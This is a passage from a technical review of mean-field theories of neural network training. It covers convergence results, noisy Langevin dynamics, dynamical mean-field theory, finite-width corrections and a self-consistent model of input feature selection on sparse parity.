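Training can miss the best density even though the loss is convex in the density, because neurons move continuously and can't jump to distant points. In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) show that the population stops moving when $\Psi$ is flat at every point where there are neurons, and that the density is optimal if every neuron sits at a global minimum of $\Psi$. A population can therefore get stuck if every neuron sits at a local minimum and there are no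 neurons at the deeper minima elsewhere.

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, found conditions under which the population cannot settle at a point where neurons of some direction could still reduce the error. The initial population must cover all directions of the input weights, and a neuron's contribution must be able to grow without limit, as it does when its output weight grows. Because the neurons move continuously, the population still covers all directions throughout training. If neurons of a certain direction could reduce the remaining error, a neuron already there can therefore grow and do so.

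However, the theorem shows only that if the infinitely wide network converges, it converges to a global minimum. Chizat and Bach could not prove that it converges, and they give no rate of convergence. The theorem also requires neurons that cover every direction, which no finite network can have. Because the slope of the ReLU jumps at zero, their proof for the ReLU had to replace each weight with its signed square.

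In their experiments with labels from a four-neuron ReLU teacher, training failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100. They compared this with a method that fixes the hidden neurons on a grid and trains only the output weights. That problem is convex and easy to solve, but the number of grid neurons it needs grows exponentially with the dimension. Both methods combine the same kind of neurons, so the first needs only a few more than the teacher has because its hidden neurons can move.

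Mei and colleagues instead bounded the distance between a real network and the density equation. They assume that training uses each example once and that labels and activations are bounded, among other conditions. If the step size is small enough, the gap in test error after training time $t$ is at most of order

$$e^{Ct}\sqrt{d/N},$$

up to logarithms, with $C$ a constant. The width therefore has to be much larger than the input dimension. Once it is, adding more neurons changes neither the path of the error nor the number of examples required.

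The exponential factor makes the bound uninformative for targets that take long to learn. For a target with information exponent 3, the neurons stay near their starting overlaps for a time of order $\sqrt d$, which is about 100 when the input dimension $d$ is 10,000. Over that time, the bound allows an error of order $e^{100C}$.

*Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks* (Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, 2018) gives conditions under which the error after training shrinks as $1/N$. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden confirmed this rate for a cubic function from physics in up to 25 dimensions. Chizat and Bach credit Justin Sirignano and Konstantinos Spiliopoulos with another independent study of the wide limit.

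### Tests of the density equation

Mei and colleagues tested the equation on a task that no single neuron can solve. Inputs from the two classes have the same mean, but their standard deviation is $1+\Delta$ in one class and $1-\Delta$ in the other. Rotating the inputs doesn't change the task, so a density that starts rotationally symmetric stays that way and can be described by the distribution of the weight vectors' lengths alone. With 800 neurons, 40-dimensional inputs and $\Delta=0.8$, the histogram of lengths closely followed the predicted curve throughout training.

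In a second task, more directly relevant to feature learning, the two classes differed in spread along only 60 of 320 dimensions, so the network had to learn which directions mattered. The density now depends on four variables per neuron: the output weight, the offset (a constant added to the neuron's summed input), and the lengths of the weight vector inside and outside the relevant subspace. The error of an 800-neuron ReLU network stayed flat for long stretches between drops, and the equation reproduced this error curve for three values of $\Delta$.

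The density equation also predicted a case where training fails. With an activation function that first falls and then rises, training reached a low error from one size of initial weights and a high error from another, and the equation tracked both runs. Both runs used the same activation function and data, and the network could represent the better solution in each, so the initial density alone determined the outcome.

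### What noise changes

Adding random noise to each neuron's weights at every step, together with weight decay of strength $\lambda$, removes this dependence on the starting point. Noise makes neurons spread from crowded regions into empty ones, which adds a diffusion term to the equation:

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot\bigl(\rho\,\nabla\Psi_\lambda\bigr)+T\,\nabla^2\rho,\qquad \Psi_\lambda=\Psi+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}|\theta|^2 .$$

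Training of this kind goes by the name of mean-field Langevin dynamics. It lowers a free energy, which is half the test error plus the weight-decay penalty, minus $T$ times the entropy of the density. Entropy is high when neurons are spread out. No region stays empty, so the population can't get stuck for lack of neurons in the right place. Under smoothness assumptions, Mei and colleagues prove that the density converges to the single minimum of the free energy,

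$$\rho_*(\theta)\propto e^{-\Psi_\lambda(\theta;\rho_*)/T}.$$

This has the form of the equilibrium distribution for Langevin training, but it describes one neuron in a potential that all the neurons produce together. The density appears on both sides, so one has to solve for it self-consistently.

However, noise can raise the final error by an amount of order $Td$, so $T$ must be at most about $1/d$ to keep the increase small. The convergence time does not depend on the width, but Mei and colleagues' proof suggests it can grow exponentially with the number of weights per neuron, and they say one can construct examples where it does.

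### Which directions the neurons find

We can know that training converges to a minimum without knowing what the hidden neurons have learned. In *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026) determine what they learn from a limited training set of $P$ noisy examples. The target is a weighted average of $M$ neurons with unit-length weight vectors $w_j^\star$ and positive coefficients $a_j^\star$ that sum to one. The inputs are Gaussian. The network has the same activation function as the target, and its neurons also have unit-length weight vectors. Training uses all the examples at every step and changes only the directions of these vectors, while every output weight stays at one.

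With one target neuron, the test error, measured as the mean squared distance to the noiseless target, is an exact sum over the moments of the density:

$$\bigl\langle(f_\rho-f^\star)^2\bigr\rangle=\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{\mu_k^2}{k!}\,\Bigl|\int w^{\otimes k}\rho(w)\,dw-(w^\star)^{\otimes k}\Bigr|^2 .$$

Here $\mu_k$ are the Hermite coefficients of the activation function, and $w^{\otimes k}$ is the table of all products of $k$ components of $w$. For $k=1$, the integral is the average weight vector, and for $k=2$ it is the table of average products of pairs of weight components. A moment whose Hermite coefficient is zero does not affect the error, so two populations that differ only in such moments make the same predictions.

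Shang and colleagues prove that a small error forces the neurons to gather around the target directions. At low temperature, the density after long training has a cluster near each $w_j^\star$, containing a share of the neurons close to $a_j^\star$. With a single target direction, nearly all neurons end up near $w^\star$ if the activation function's information exponent is odd. If the exponent is even, they can end up near either $w^\star$ or $-w^\star$, because the lowest moment that affects the error is the same for both.

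The clusters form even though the entropy term favors spread-out neurons. When the temperature is far above one, this term dominates and the clusters disappear.

Once the neurons have gathered, there is much less left to estimate, because the learned function lies close to a space of at most $M(d+1)$ dimensions, spanned by the target neurons and small rotations of them. If the temperature is at most about $1/P$, the test error is of order $Md/P$ up to logarithms, or about the number of unknown weights divided by the number of examples. For regression with the network's initial kernel, Shang and colleagues cite a lower bound of order $d^k/P$ times the variance of the label noise, where $k$ is the information exponent. For $M=1$, $d=100$, $k=3$ and a million examples, the two rates are 0.0001 and 1, ignoring constants, logarithms and the noise variance.

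They also prove that the kernel moves a definite distance away from its initial form. Their definition of feature learning requires this change, but it also requires that the leading directions of the new kernel contain most of the target and that the final predictor use them. A large change in directions unrelated to the task would therefore not count as feature learning.

The low error rate is compatible with the slow searches of the previous section, where one-pass training on a target with exponent $k$ needed about $d^{k-1}$ examples. Shang and colleagues describe where training ends, and their upper bound on the time to get there grows exponentially with the number of examples. Their theorem establishes how much data is needed to identify the hidden directions, but leaves open whether training finds them in a practical time.

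How well the network's activation function matches the target's also matters. Shang and colleagues construct a target that has one direction and a different activation function from the network's. This form of training does not approach the correct function for that target, however many examples it gets. They suggest that trainable output weights may be essential in such cases. When the target has many directions, the constants in the general bound can grow very quickly with $M$ unless the directions are almost perpendicular.

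### Following activations instead of weights

The density of weights is hard to use in deep networks because a neuron in the second hidden layer has one input weight for every neuron in the first, so the dimension of the density grows with the width. Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan avoided this in 2022 with a dynamical mean-field theory, which tracks how neurons respond to the training inputs instead of tracking their weights. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) reviews the theory and extends it to finite width.

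Suppose we divide the output by $\gamma N$ and multiply the learning rate by $\gamma^2N$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of feature learning. The output then changes at the same initial speed for every $\gamma$, but the hidden neurons move at a speed proportional to $\gamma$.

A two-layer network is enough to show how the theory works. Let $h_\mu(t)$ be a neuron's summed input on training example $\mu$ at time $t$, here with the factor $1/\sqrt d$ written out, so that $h_\mu=w\cdot x_\mu/\sqrt d$. Let $g_\mu=a\,\phi'(h_\mu)$ be the gradient signal that reaches the neuron, and $\Delta_\mu=y_\mu-f(x_\mu)$ the current error on the example. Gradient descent on half the mean squared error, in continuous time, gives

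$$h_\mu(t)=h_\mu(0)+\frac{\gamma}{P}\int_0^t\!ds\sum_{\nu}\Delta_\nu(s)\,g_\nu(s)\,\frac{x_\mu\cdot x_\nu}{d},\qquad a(t)=a(0)+\frac{\gamma}{P}\int_0^t\!ds\sum_\nu\Delta_\nu(s)\,\phi(h_\nu(s)).$$

The other neurons affect this one only through the errors $\Delta_\nu$. In an infinitely wide network the errors evolve deterministically, so every neuron follows the same equations and differs from the others only in its random starting values. One representative neuron with random starting values therefore describes the whole layer.

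Averages over this neuron give two kernels, one for activations and one for gradient signals, each at a pair of inputs and a pair of times:

$$\Phi_{\mu\nu}(t,s)=\langle\phi(h_\mu(t))\,\phi(h_\nu(s))\rangle,\qquad G_{\mu\nu}(t,s)=\langle g_\mu(t)\,g_\nu(s)\rangle .$$

Applying the chain rule to the output shows how the kernels drive the predictions:

$$\frac{df(x_\mu)}{dt}=\frac1P\sum_\nu\Bigl[\Phi_{\mu\nu}(t,t)+G_{\mu\nu}(t,t)\,\frac{x_\mu\cdot x_\nu}{d}\Bigr]\Delta_\nu(t).$$

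The equations form a loop in which the kernels determine the errors, the errors drive the representative neuron, and averages over copies of the neuron give the kernels. One can solve them by guessing the kernels, computing the errors, simulating many copies of the neuron, averaging over them to get new kernels, and repeating until the kernels stop changing. In deeper layers, the activation kernel of the layer below replaces $x_\mu\cdot x_\nu/d$. That kernel changes during training, so the equations involve its values at pairs of different times.

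The bracket in the last equation is the neural tangent kernel. The parameter $\gamma$ does not appear in the equation, so it affects predictions only by changing the two kernels. At $\gamma=0$, neither $h$ nor $a$ moves, so both kernels keep their initial values and the equation describes the fixed-kernel regime. Standard scaling corresponds to $\gamma=1/\sqrt N$, which goes to zero as the network widens. Huang and Deng caution that the change from lazy training to feature learning may or may not be sharp, depending on the model.

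In this theory, the labels and the history of the two kernels determine the predictions on the training inputs. Including a new input in the same averages gives the prediction for that input.

This completeness makes the theory computationally demanding. With $P$ examples and $S$ time steps, each kernel in a deep layer is a table of $(PS)^2$ numbers. For a hundred steps, the table has a million entries with ten examples and ten billion with a thousand.

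### Networks of finite width

In a network of finite width $N$, the kernels and predictions depend on the random initial weights. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that they scatter around their infinite-width values by about $1/\sqrt N$, so their variance falls as $1/N$. This variance depends on the noise from averaging each kernel over a finite number of neurons, and on how that noise propagates through the equations of the loop to later layers, later times and the predictions. Computing it requires the covariance between every pair of kernel entries, which is $10^{12}$ numbers for ten examples and a hundred steps.

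The calculation is simplest when the kernel hardly changes. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained 500 two-layer ReLU networks of width 100 on ten random examples with $\gamma=0.05$. The theory predicted well how the variance of the errors across the networks changed during training.

With stronger feature learning, noise in the kernels and noise in the predictions influence each other. In two-layer networks, this interaction can reduce the final variance, and networks with larger $\gamma$ come closer to their infinite-width limit. In deeper networks with large $\gamma$, kernel noise can build up strongly from layer to layer, but the task-related part of the activation kernels still grows relative to the noise.

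Bordelon and Pehlevan also trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. As the theory predicts, the outputs varied less between runs when the networks were wider or learned features more strongly. Averaging the outputs of many networks removes random scatter, but finite width still changed how long training took. Bordelon and Pehlevan attribute this systematic effect to a shift in the average tangent kernel that hurts learning.

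The infinite-width theory becomes less accurate as the training set grows. In a two-layer model with more weights than data, a larger training set increased finite-width effects, though stronger feature learning reduced them. For large training sets or realistic tasks, corrections beyond the leading $1/N$ term appear to matter. The theory is most reliable when the width far exceeds the number of examples, but few practical networks are that wide.

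### Why the kernel alone does not predict its own future

One can also start from the network's predictions instead of its neurons. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, write the error as a function $e=f-y$ over all inputs. The tangent-kernel equation for gradient descent then becomes $de/dt=-Me$, where the operator $M$ is the current tangent kernel. An error along an eigendirection of $M$ shrinks at a rate equal to that direction's eigenvalue.

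Predicting all of training also requires knowing how $M$ changes. Its rate of change depends on second derivatives of the network's output with respect to the weights, whose rate of change depends on third derivatives, and so on. So two networks with the same errors and the same $M$ at one moment can still develop differently. Dynamical mean-field theory closes the equations by taking the width to infinity and following the representative neuron.

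Zhang and colleagues keep only $e$ and $M$ and treat the missing information statistically. Many weight settings can produce the same function, and noisy training tends to favour functions that more settings produce. An operator $B$ measures how quickly the number of settings falls off as the function moves in each direction, so directions with small eigenvalues of $B$ are cheap. Expanding around the current state gives a free energy with two parts. One favours turning the fastest direction of $M$ towards the remaining error. The other comes from the noise and is, up to a constant,

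$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\log\det\bigl(M^{-1}+B\bigr),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the strength of the noise.

Through this second part, noise favours a kernel that learns fastest in directions where $B$ is small. Suppose there are two directions, and $M$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1 while $B$ has eigenvalues 1 and 3. If the larger eigenvalue of $M$ is paired with the smaller eigenvalue of $B$, the determinant is $(\tfrac14+1)(1+3)=5$. The opposite pairing gives $(\tfrac14+3)(1+1)=6.5$ and therefore a higher free energy. For ReLU networks, Zhang and colleagues argue under further statistical assumptions that $B$ is small in smooth directions, because the network has to move fewer of the boundaries where its neurons switch on and off. This would explain why networks tend to learn smooth functions first even while their kernels change.

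The effect grows with the noise and vanishes without it. The derivation assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction of function space. Training on fresh examples with heavy label noise approximately meets this assumption, but training on small batches from a fixed set does not, because the noise then depends on the current errors and is confined to a limited number of directions. The result also covers only the kernel's tendency to turn towards smooth directions. These directions may be irrelevant to the task, so turning towards them improves prediction only if the target is smooth too.

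## Self-consistent equations for the onset of feature learning

The equation for the equilibrium density of neurons under noisy training is self-consistent, meaning that its solution must reproduce the averages that appear in the equation. Some self-consistent equations have a nonzero solution only beyond a threshold. In their 2025 mean-field model, Göring and colleagues use such an equation to explain why a network's performance on sparse parity jumps as its training set grows.

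### The magnet equation

In a simple model of a magnet, each atom points up ($+1$) or down ($-1$) and tends to line up with its neighbours. The model is hard to solve because the neighbours also respond to the atom. Mean-field theory replaces them by their average direction $m$. An atom then points up with probability proportional to $e^{bm}$ and down with probability proportional to $e^{-bm}$, where $b$ is the strength of the coupling divided by the temperature. Its average direction is $(e^{bm}-e^{-bm})/(e^{bm}+e^{-bm})=\tanh(bm)$. All atoms are alike, so this average must equal the $m$ we started with:

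$$m=\tanh(bm).$$

For positive $m$, $\tanh(bm)$ is always smaller than $bm$. If $b$ is below 1, the right side is therefore smaller than $m$, and the only solution is $m=0$, which describes a magnet with no overall direction. At $b=1.2$, zero is still a solution, but it is unstable. Putting 0.01 into the right side gives about 0.012, putting that back in gives about 0.0144, and after many repetitions the value settles at about 0.66. Starting from $-0.01$ leads to $-0.66$.

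The solution rises steeply near the threshold, and is already 0.17 at $b=1.01$, one per cent past the threshold. Physicists call this a phase transition and say that it breaks a symmetry, because the atoms align in one direction although the equation is the same for both.

### One neuron in the average field of the others

Göring and colleagues apply the same method to the posterior of a two-layer network with standard scaling. They divide the squared error by the number of examples and write the noise variance as $\kappa^2$, which equals $T/P$ in terms of the temperature $T$ used so far. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-H}$, and multiplying out the squared error splits $H$ into four parts:

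$$H=\sum_i\Bigl[\frac{a_i^2}{2\sigma_a^2}+\frac{d\,|w_i|^2}{2\sigma_w^2}\Bigr]+\sum_i\frac{a_i^2\,q(w_i)}{2\kappa^2N}-\sum_i\frac{a_i\,J(w_i)}{\kappa^2\sqrt N}+\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{a_ia_j}{2\kappa^2N}\bigl\langle\phi(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi(w_j\cdot x)\bigr\rangle .$$

The angle brackets are averages over the training examples. The first term penalises large weights. The next is the self-energy, where $q(w)=\langle\phi(w\cdot x)^2\rangle$, which penalises a neuron for a large output regardless of the labels. The term with the minus sign rewards alignment with the data, measured by $J(w)=\langle y\,\phi(w\cdot x)\rangle$. The last term is the interaction between neurons, which penalises two neurons for making the same contribution.

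Only the interaction makes the problem hard. It depends on the summed output of all the other neurons, and mean-field theory replaces this sum by the network's average output. Suppose that average is $m\,y(x)$, where the coefficient $m$ is 0 if the network has learned nothing about the target and 1 if it has learned it fully. The interaction then has the same form as the alignment part with the opposite sign, and the energy of a single neuron is

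$$h(a,w)=\frac{a^2}{2\sigma_a^2}+\frac{d\,|w|^2}{2\sigma_w^2}+\frac{a^2q(w)}{2\kappa^2N}-\frac{(1-m)\,a\,J(w)}{\kappa^2\sqrt N}.$$

The factor $1-m$ is the share of the target that the network still lacks. With few examples, the output also contains unwanted products of inputs, and the full theory has a separate coefficient and equation for each.

To close the loop, one computes $m$ from the neurons, as $m=\sqrt N\,\langle aJ(w)\rangle$ with the average taken over the distribution $e^{-h}$. For fixed input weights, the output weight $a$ is Gaussian, and inserting its mean gives the fixed-point equation

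$$m=(1-m)\,\Bigl\langle\frac{J(w)^2}{\kappa^2/\sigma_a^2+q(w)/N}\Bigr\rangle_{w},$$

where the distribution of $w$ again depends on $m$.

In an infinitely wide network, the input weights keep their prior distribution, and the equation reduces to kernel ridge regression. With plentiful data, the solution is $m=\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa^2)$, where $\lambda=\sigma_a^2\langle J^2\rangle$ is the fixed kernel's eigenvalue for the target. As the noise falls, $m$ rises smoothly, without any threshold.

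### Why alignment starts suddenly

At finite width the data do change the distribution of input weights. Averaging over $a$ multiplies the prior for $w$ by a slowly varying factor and by the exponential of a reward,

$$\frac{(1-m)^2\,J(w)^2}{2\kappa^2\,\bigl(\kappa^2N/\sigma_a^2+q(w)\bigr)} .$$

The reward contains the square of $J$ because the two layers reinforce each other. Better-aligned input weights lead to a larger output weight, which in turn strengthens the pull on the input weights.

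A random neuron receives almost none of this reward. If the weights on the four relevant inputs are small compared with the whole weight vector, a ReLU neuron has

$$J\approx-\frac{w_1w_2w_3w_4}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,|w|^3}.$$

With 35 inputs and a weight vector of length one, a typical weight is about 0.17 and $|J|$ is about 0.0003. A weight vector of the same length with ½ on each relevant input and zero elsewhere has $|J|=1/8$, nearly 400 times as large.

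Moving the four weights from zero to ½ raises the weight penalty by 17.5 (with $\sigma_w=\sigma_a=1$). For 512 neurons and $m=0$, the reward for this move is 0.14 at $\kappa=0.1$, 9 at $\kappa=0.03$ and 28 at $\kappa=0.02$. The relative probability of the aligned weights is the exponential of the reward minus the penalty, so they are thousands of times less likely than weights near zero at $\kappa=0.03$, but more than ten thousand times more likely at $\kappa=0.02$.

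Once some neurons align, $m$ rises and the factor $(1-m)^2$ reduces the reward for the rest to align. Aligned atoms in a magnet make other atoms more likely to line up, whereas aligned neurons leave less error for the others to reduce, and the reinforcement happens inside each neuron. Göring and colleagues show that the right side of their equation falls as $m$ grows, so the equation has only one solution at each noise level.

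To find the threshold, they assume unlimited data and keep only the best direction for the input weights, which has equal weights on the $k$ relevant inputs. For large $d$, the critical noise variance is then

$$\kappa_c^2\approx\frac{|D_k|\,\sigma_a\sigma_w}{\sqrt{N\,k\,d}},$$

where $D_k$ is the value of $J$ for a neuron with weight one on each relevant input, and $D_4=-1/4$. For 512 neurons and 35 inputs, this puts the critical $\kappa$ at about 0.03. Above it, $m$ is zero. Below it, $m$ grows continuously, and the same calculation gives 0.46 at half the critical noise variance and 0.84 at a tenth of it.

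A small training set can also prevent alignment, because many wrong weight directions then correlate with the labels by chance. The largest ratio $J^2/q$ among these directions is of order $d/P$, compared with $1/32$ for the correct direction. For 35 inputs, the two ratios are equal at roughly a thousand examples, the upper end of the range where the trained networks jumped. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Göring and colleagues compute the dependence on $P$ numerically, since the critical noise is easier to analyse than the critical sample size.

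### Nine neurons out of 512

Göring and colleagues found the jump on four-input parity in a larger set of experiments with the same 512-neuron ReLU networks. They used ten training-set sizes from 10 to 10,000 examples and seven values of $\kappa$ from 0.0005 to 0.1, with three runs per combination, each up to 7.5 million steps.

At $\kappa=0.005$, the noise level where the jump appeared, the coefficient $m$ in the plain mean-field theory also stays at zero up to a critical number of examples. The theory thus correctly predicts a threshold and its rough location. But across the whole grid, its boundary between high and low test error is blurrier than the real one and shifted from it, and the error it predicts after the onset is too high.

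The trained networks' weights suggest why. After the transition, only 9 of the 512 neurons correlated strongly with the target. In those nine, the weights were much larger on the four relevant inputs than on the other 31. Göring and colleagues call this input feature selection.

Selection reinforces itself because $J$ is proportional to the product of the four relevant weights while they are small. Growth in any one of them therefore strengthens the pull on the other three, and doubling all four makes $J$ sixteen times as large. A weight on an irrelevant input only adds to the self-energy, so the data push it towards zero.

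In the plain theory, the relevant weights also become more widely distributed than the others, but much less so than in the trained networks. Göring and colleagues suspect that this weaker selection accounts for the excess error, and they attribute it to the averaging, which removes the interactions between individual neurons.

A small example shows how large an error the averaging can cause. Sixteen neurons with weights of equal size on the four relevant inputs, one for each possible pattern of signs, can sum to exactly $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ with suitable output weights. A network can therefore reach $m=1$ with these neurons alone. In the fixed-point equation without noise, each of them contributes $J^2/q=1/32$, which gives $m=(1-m)\cdot16/32$, so $m=1/3$. The equation counts each neuron's own contribution twice, once in the self-energy and once in $m$. The resulting error is large when a few neurons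 account for nearly all of $m$, but small when hundreds contribute. With all 512 aligned neurons, the equation would give $m=0.94$.

### A separate variance for every input

The original prior gives every input weight the same variance, $\sigma_w^2/d$, so a large weight is equally expensive on every input. Göring and colleagues keep the mean-field equations but give each input $j$ its own variance $v_j$, which the theory has to determine along with $m$. The idea comes from automatic relevance determination, a Bayesian method from the 1990s, and they call the extended theory MF-ARD. The condition for $v_j$ is

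$$v_j=\frac{\nu\,\sigma_w^2/d+N\,\langle w_j^2\rangle}{\nu+N}.$$

This is a weighted average of the initial variance and the actual mean square of the weights on input $j$. A larger constant $\nu$ keeps the variance closer to its initial value. In the parity experiment, $\nu$ was 8 and the width was 512, so the initial variance had a weight of only 1.5 per cent.

The new condition creates a feedback loop. If the weights on a relevant input grow, $v_j$ grows with them, which reduces the penalty on large weights for that input and lets them grow further. Weights of ½ on the four relevant inputs incur a penalty of 17.5 under the original prior with 35 inputs. If the four variances rise from 1/35 to 1/4, the penalty falls to 2.

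With this change, the theory closely matches the position and sharpness of the trained networks' boundary. It also reproduces the wide, heavy-tailed distribution of the relevant weights and the small number of strongly specialised neurons. Moderate noise of about $\kappa=0.05$ lowered the number of examples the trained networks needed to learn the target, and the extended theory also shows the resulting kink in the boundary.

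Göring and colleagues also compare the extended theory with trained networks of 1,024 neurons on Gaussian inputs in 18 dimensions. The target was the fourth Hermite polynomial of a single direction with only two nonzero components. They report that the theory captures the networks' transition.

### The theorem on input dimension

They also prove that the critical noise $\kappa_c^2$ for the parity of $k$ out of $d$ inputs is of order $1/\sqrt{dk}$ in the plain theory and $1/\sqrt k$ in the extended one. Increasing $d$ from 35 to 3,500 therefore lowers the threshold tenfold in the plain theory but leaves its order unchanged in the extended one. The theories differ because the total penalty on the relevant weights is proportional to $dk$ when the weights on all inputs have variance $\sigma_w^2/d$, but only to $k$ once the variances of the relevant weights have grown to order one.

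The proof assumes ReLU activations, unlimited data and a weight distribution concentrated on the best direction. The number of relevant inputs must also be one or even, because $D_k$ is zero for larger odd numbers. A ReLU network without offsets cannot represent parities of those sizes.

The argument depends much more on another assumption, that after a number of iterations that does not grow with $d$, the mean square of every relevant weight exceeds that of every irrelevant weight by a fixed amount, independent of $d$. All the mean squares start at about $1/d$, so in high dimensions a fixed difference means that the relevant weights have already grown far beyond their initial size, although Göring and colleagues describe it as a very small initial difference. The theorem shows that the extended theory amplifies a preference for the relevant inputs without a penalty that grows with $d$, but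 not how the network acquires that preference, which was the hard part of the task for a fixed kernel.

The theorem also does not give a sufficient number of examples. That number has to grow at least slowly with $d$, because a larger $d$ means more candidate products to tell apart. *Feature Learning via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Suzuki, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves that mean-field Langevin dynamics can learn a $k$-input parity from a number of examples that grows as a power of $d$, with an exponent that does not depend on $k$. However, the computing time in its analysis grows exponentially with $d$.

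The version of the work for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, *How feature learning breaks the curse of dimensionality in isotropic data*, makes broader claims. Göring, Nam and colleagues compare the theory with the $d^k$ examples that the tangent kernel needs, and attribute the whole gap to the difference between relevant and irrelevant weights. They trace that difference to regularisation whose effective strength varies from input to input, which they say kernels cannot have. Single-index models, whose targets depend on one direction, are now a main test case alongside parity.

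The ICML version and a shorter companion paper, *Weight Anisotropy in Mean-Field Theory*, also describe the fault of the plain theory more precisely. Standard mean-field theory tracks only first moments. In the equations above, the neurons influence each other only through averages of $aJ(w)$, so a change in the spread of the weights on one input has no direct effect on the other neurons. Including the variances $v_j$ lets the neurons also influence each other through the second moments $\langle w_j^2\rangle$.

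### Does the extension explain the selection?

The extended theory reproduces the trained networks by changing their training rule. In a real network, weight decay is equally strong on every input throughout training, with no adaptive variance, and the nine specialised neurons incur the full penalty for their large weights. In the theory, all neurons share a penalty that becomes weaker on the relevant inputs. Göring and colleagues acknowledge this choice and argue that the essential sign of selection is the heavy-tailed distribution of the weights, whatever interactions produce it. They therefore choose a prior that allows such a distribution.

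Automatic relevance determination is also a method designed to select inputs. *Joint Model and Data Sparsification via the Marginal Likelihood* (Timans, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a practical Bayesian way to obtain sparse features, by choosing the variances under which the observed data are most probable. A theory that contains it will tend to find a few relevant inputs whenever a few are enough, so the extended theory is expected to select inputs on sparse parity. The result is informative because the theory does so at the right noise levels and sample sizes, with a constant $\nu$ too small compared with $N$ to allow much tuning.

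Göring and colleagues' method of solving the equations somewhat weakens even this evidence. They simulate 512 representative neurons by Langevin training, holding the average prediction fixed for a few steps before updating it. Strictly, the neurons should reach equilibrium between updates, but they get only 12 steps at first and 2 later. Because the updates are so frequent and the network also has 512 neurons, the calculation is not very different from training the network itself, so agreement is a weaker test than agreement with a closed formula would have been.

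A simple test of the theory would be to apply the same random rotation to all the inputs before training. The distribution of initial weights, the weight decay and the noise are the same in every direction, so the trained network would do equally well on average. But each relevant direction would now be a mixture of all 35 inputs, and no set of separate variances could single it out. The extended theory should then lose most of its advantage over the plain one. Both published tests use targets that depend on a few individual inputs, so they cannot reveal this weakness. A theory whose predictions were also unaffected by rotation would need the full covariance matrix of the weights instead of $d$ variances.

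The evidence that input selection causes better predictions is stronger than the evidence for this particular derivation of it. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which the researchers made the selection by hand. On data where only some input directions carried information, a one-hidden-layer network that learned features did better than its tangent kernel. The researchers then shrank the uninformative input directions by a constant factor and trained the same fixed kernel on the rescaled inputs. Its learning curve became very similar to that of the feature-learning network. The hidden layer did not adapt to the labels during that training, so rescaling the inputs alone accounted for most of the advantage.

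The extended theory also has this property in its infinite-width limit, where it becomes kernel regression with a kernel that depends on the variances $v_j$. The claim that kernels cannot vary their regularisation between inputs is therefore true only of kernels that treat all inputs alike.

Recursive feature machines are kernel methods that repeatedly rescale their inputs according to how strongly the current predictions depend on them. *On Feature Learning of Recursive Feature Machines and Automatic Relevance Determination* shows that both the version with one scale per input and automatic relevance determination amount to a weighted selection of inputs. Recursive feature machines compute the scales from gradients of the predictions, while automatic relevance determination computes them by maximum likelihood. Since different rules can produce the same kind of selection, finding it in a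 trained network does not reveal which rule produced it.

### Other data and deeper networks

Sparse parity on independent, balanced inputs is an extreme case, because no single relevant input is correlated with the target. A slight imbalance introduces a correlation. For example, if each input has mean 0.5 instead of zero, $x_1$ has a covariance of about 0.09 with the product $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, and a neuron can start to give $x_1$ more weight before it has learned the other three. *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) shows that random biases of this sort make low-dimensional targets efficiently learnable. The sharp threshold of the balanced case may therefore be uncommon in real data, where inputs are rarely balanced.

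Unequal input variances and correlations between inputs also matter. For a single neuron trained on Gaussian inputs, Braun, Ha Quang and Imaizumi, in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, bound the number of examples by a quantity that depends on the covariance of the inputs, its alignment with the target direction, and the information exponent, but does not explicitly depend on the input dimension. Such inputs have different scales before training begins, which can help or hinder the network depending on the target direction. The mean-field model does not cover this case because it starts from inputs of equal scale.

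Selecting a few inputs can also hurt performance. On a task that needs many inputs at once, a feedback loop that makes strong inputs stronger could discard useful information. Petrini and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* that learning sparse features can make networks generalise worse. Göring and colleagues cite this work when they name smooth or widely distributed representations as an open problem for their theory.

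Deeper networks raise a more basic difficulty. Each variance $v_j$ belongs to one input, which keeps its meaning throughout training. The inputs to the second hidden layer are the neurons of the first, which are interchangeable at the start and change roles as they learn, so each variance would have to track a neuron whose role is changing. In convolutional networks, one filter acts on many parts of an image, so a weight does not belong to a single input either. Göring and colleagues leave both architectures open, along with attention layers and the question of how the equilibrium they describe relates to the course of training.

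## How hidden-layer kernels adapt to the data

Neurons in a deep layer change roles during training, but the training inputs stay fixed, so one can describe each layer by its kernel, a $P\times P$ matrix with one entry for every pair of the $P$ training inputs. Dynamical mean-field theory tracks these kernels through time, but describing the network after long noisy training requires only their final values.

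Theorists disagree about how training changes hidden-layer kernels. In some theories, training multiplies the whole kernel by a single number. In others, the kernel grows mainly in directions that matter for the task. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) sorts theories of feature learning by this difference, "rescaling v. adaptive".

### Why layers interact only through kernels

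*Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning* (Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel, 2021) argues that the layers of a wide network affect each other only through second-order statistics. For each pair of data points, these are the average product of the neurons' pre-activations and the average product of their activations. The argument covers fully connected and convolutional networks trained to equilibrium with noisy gradient descent.

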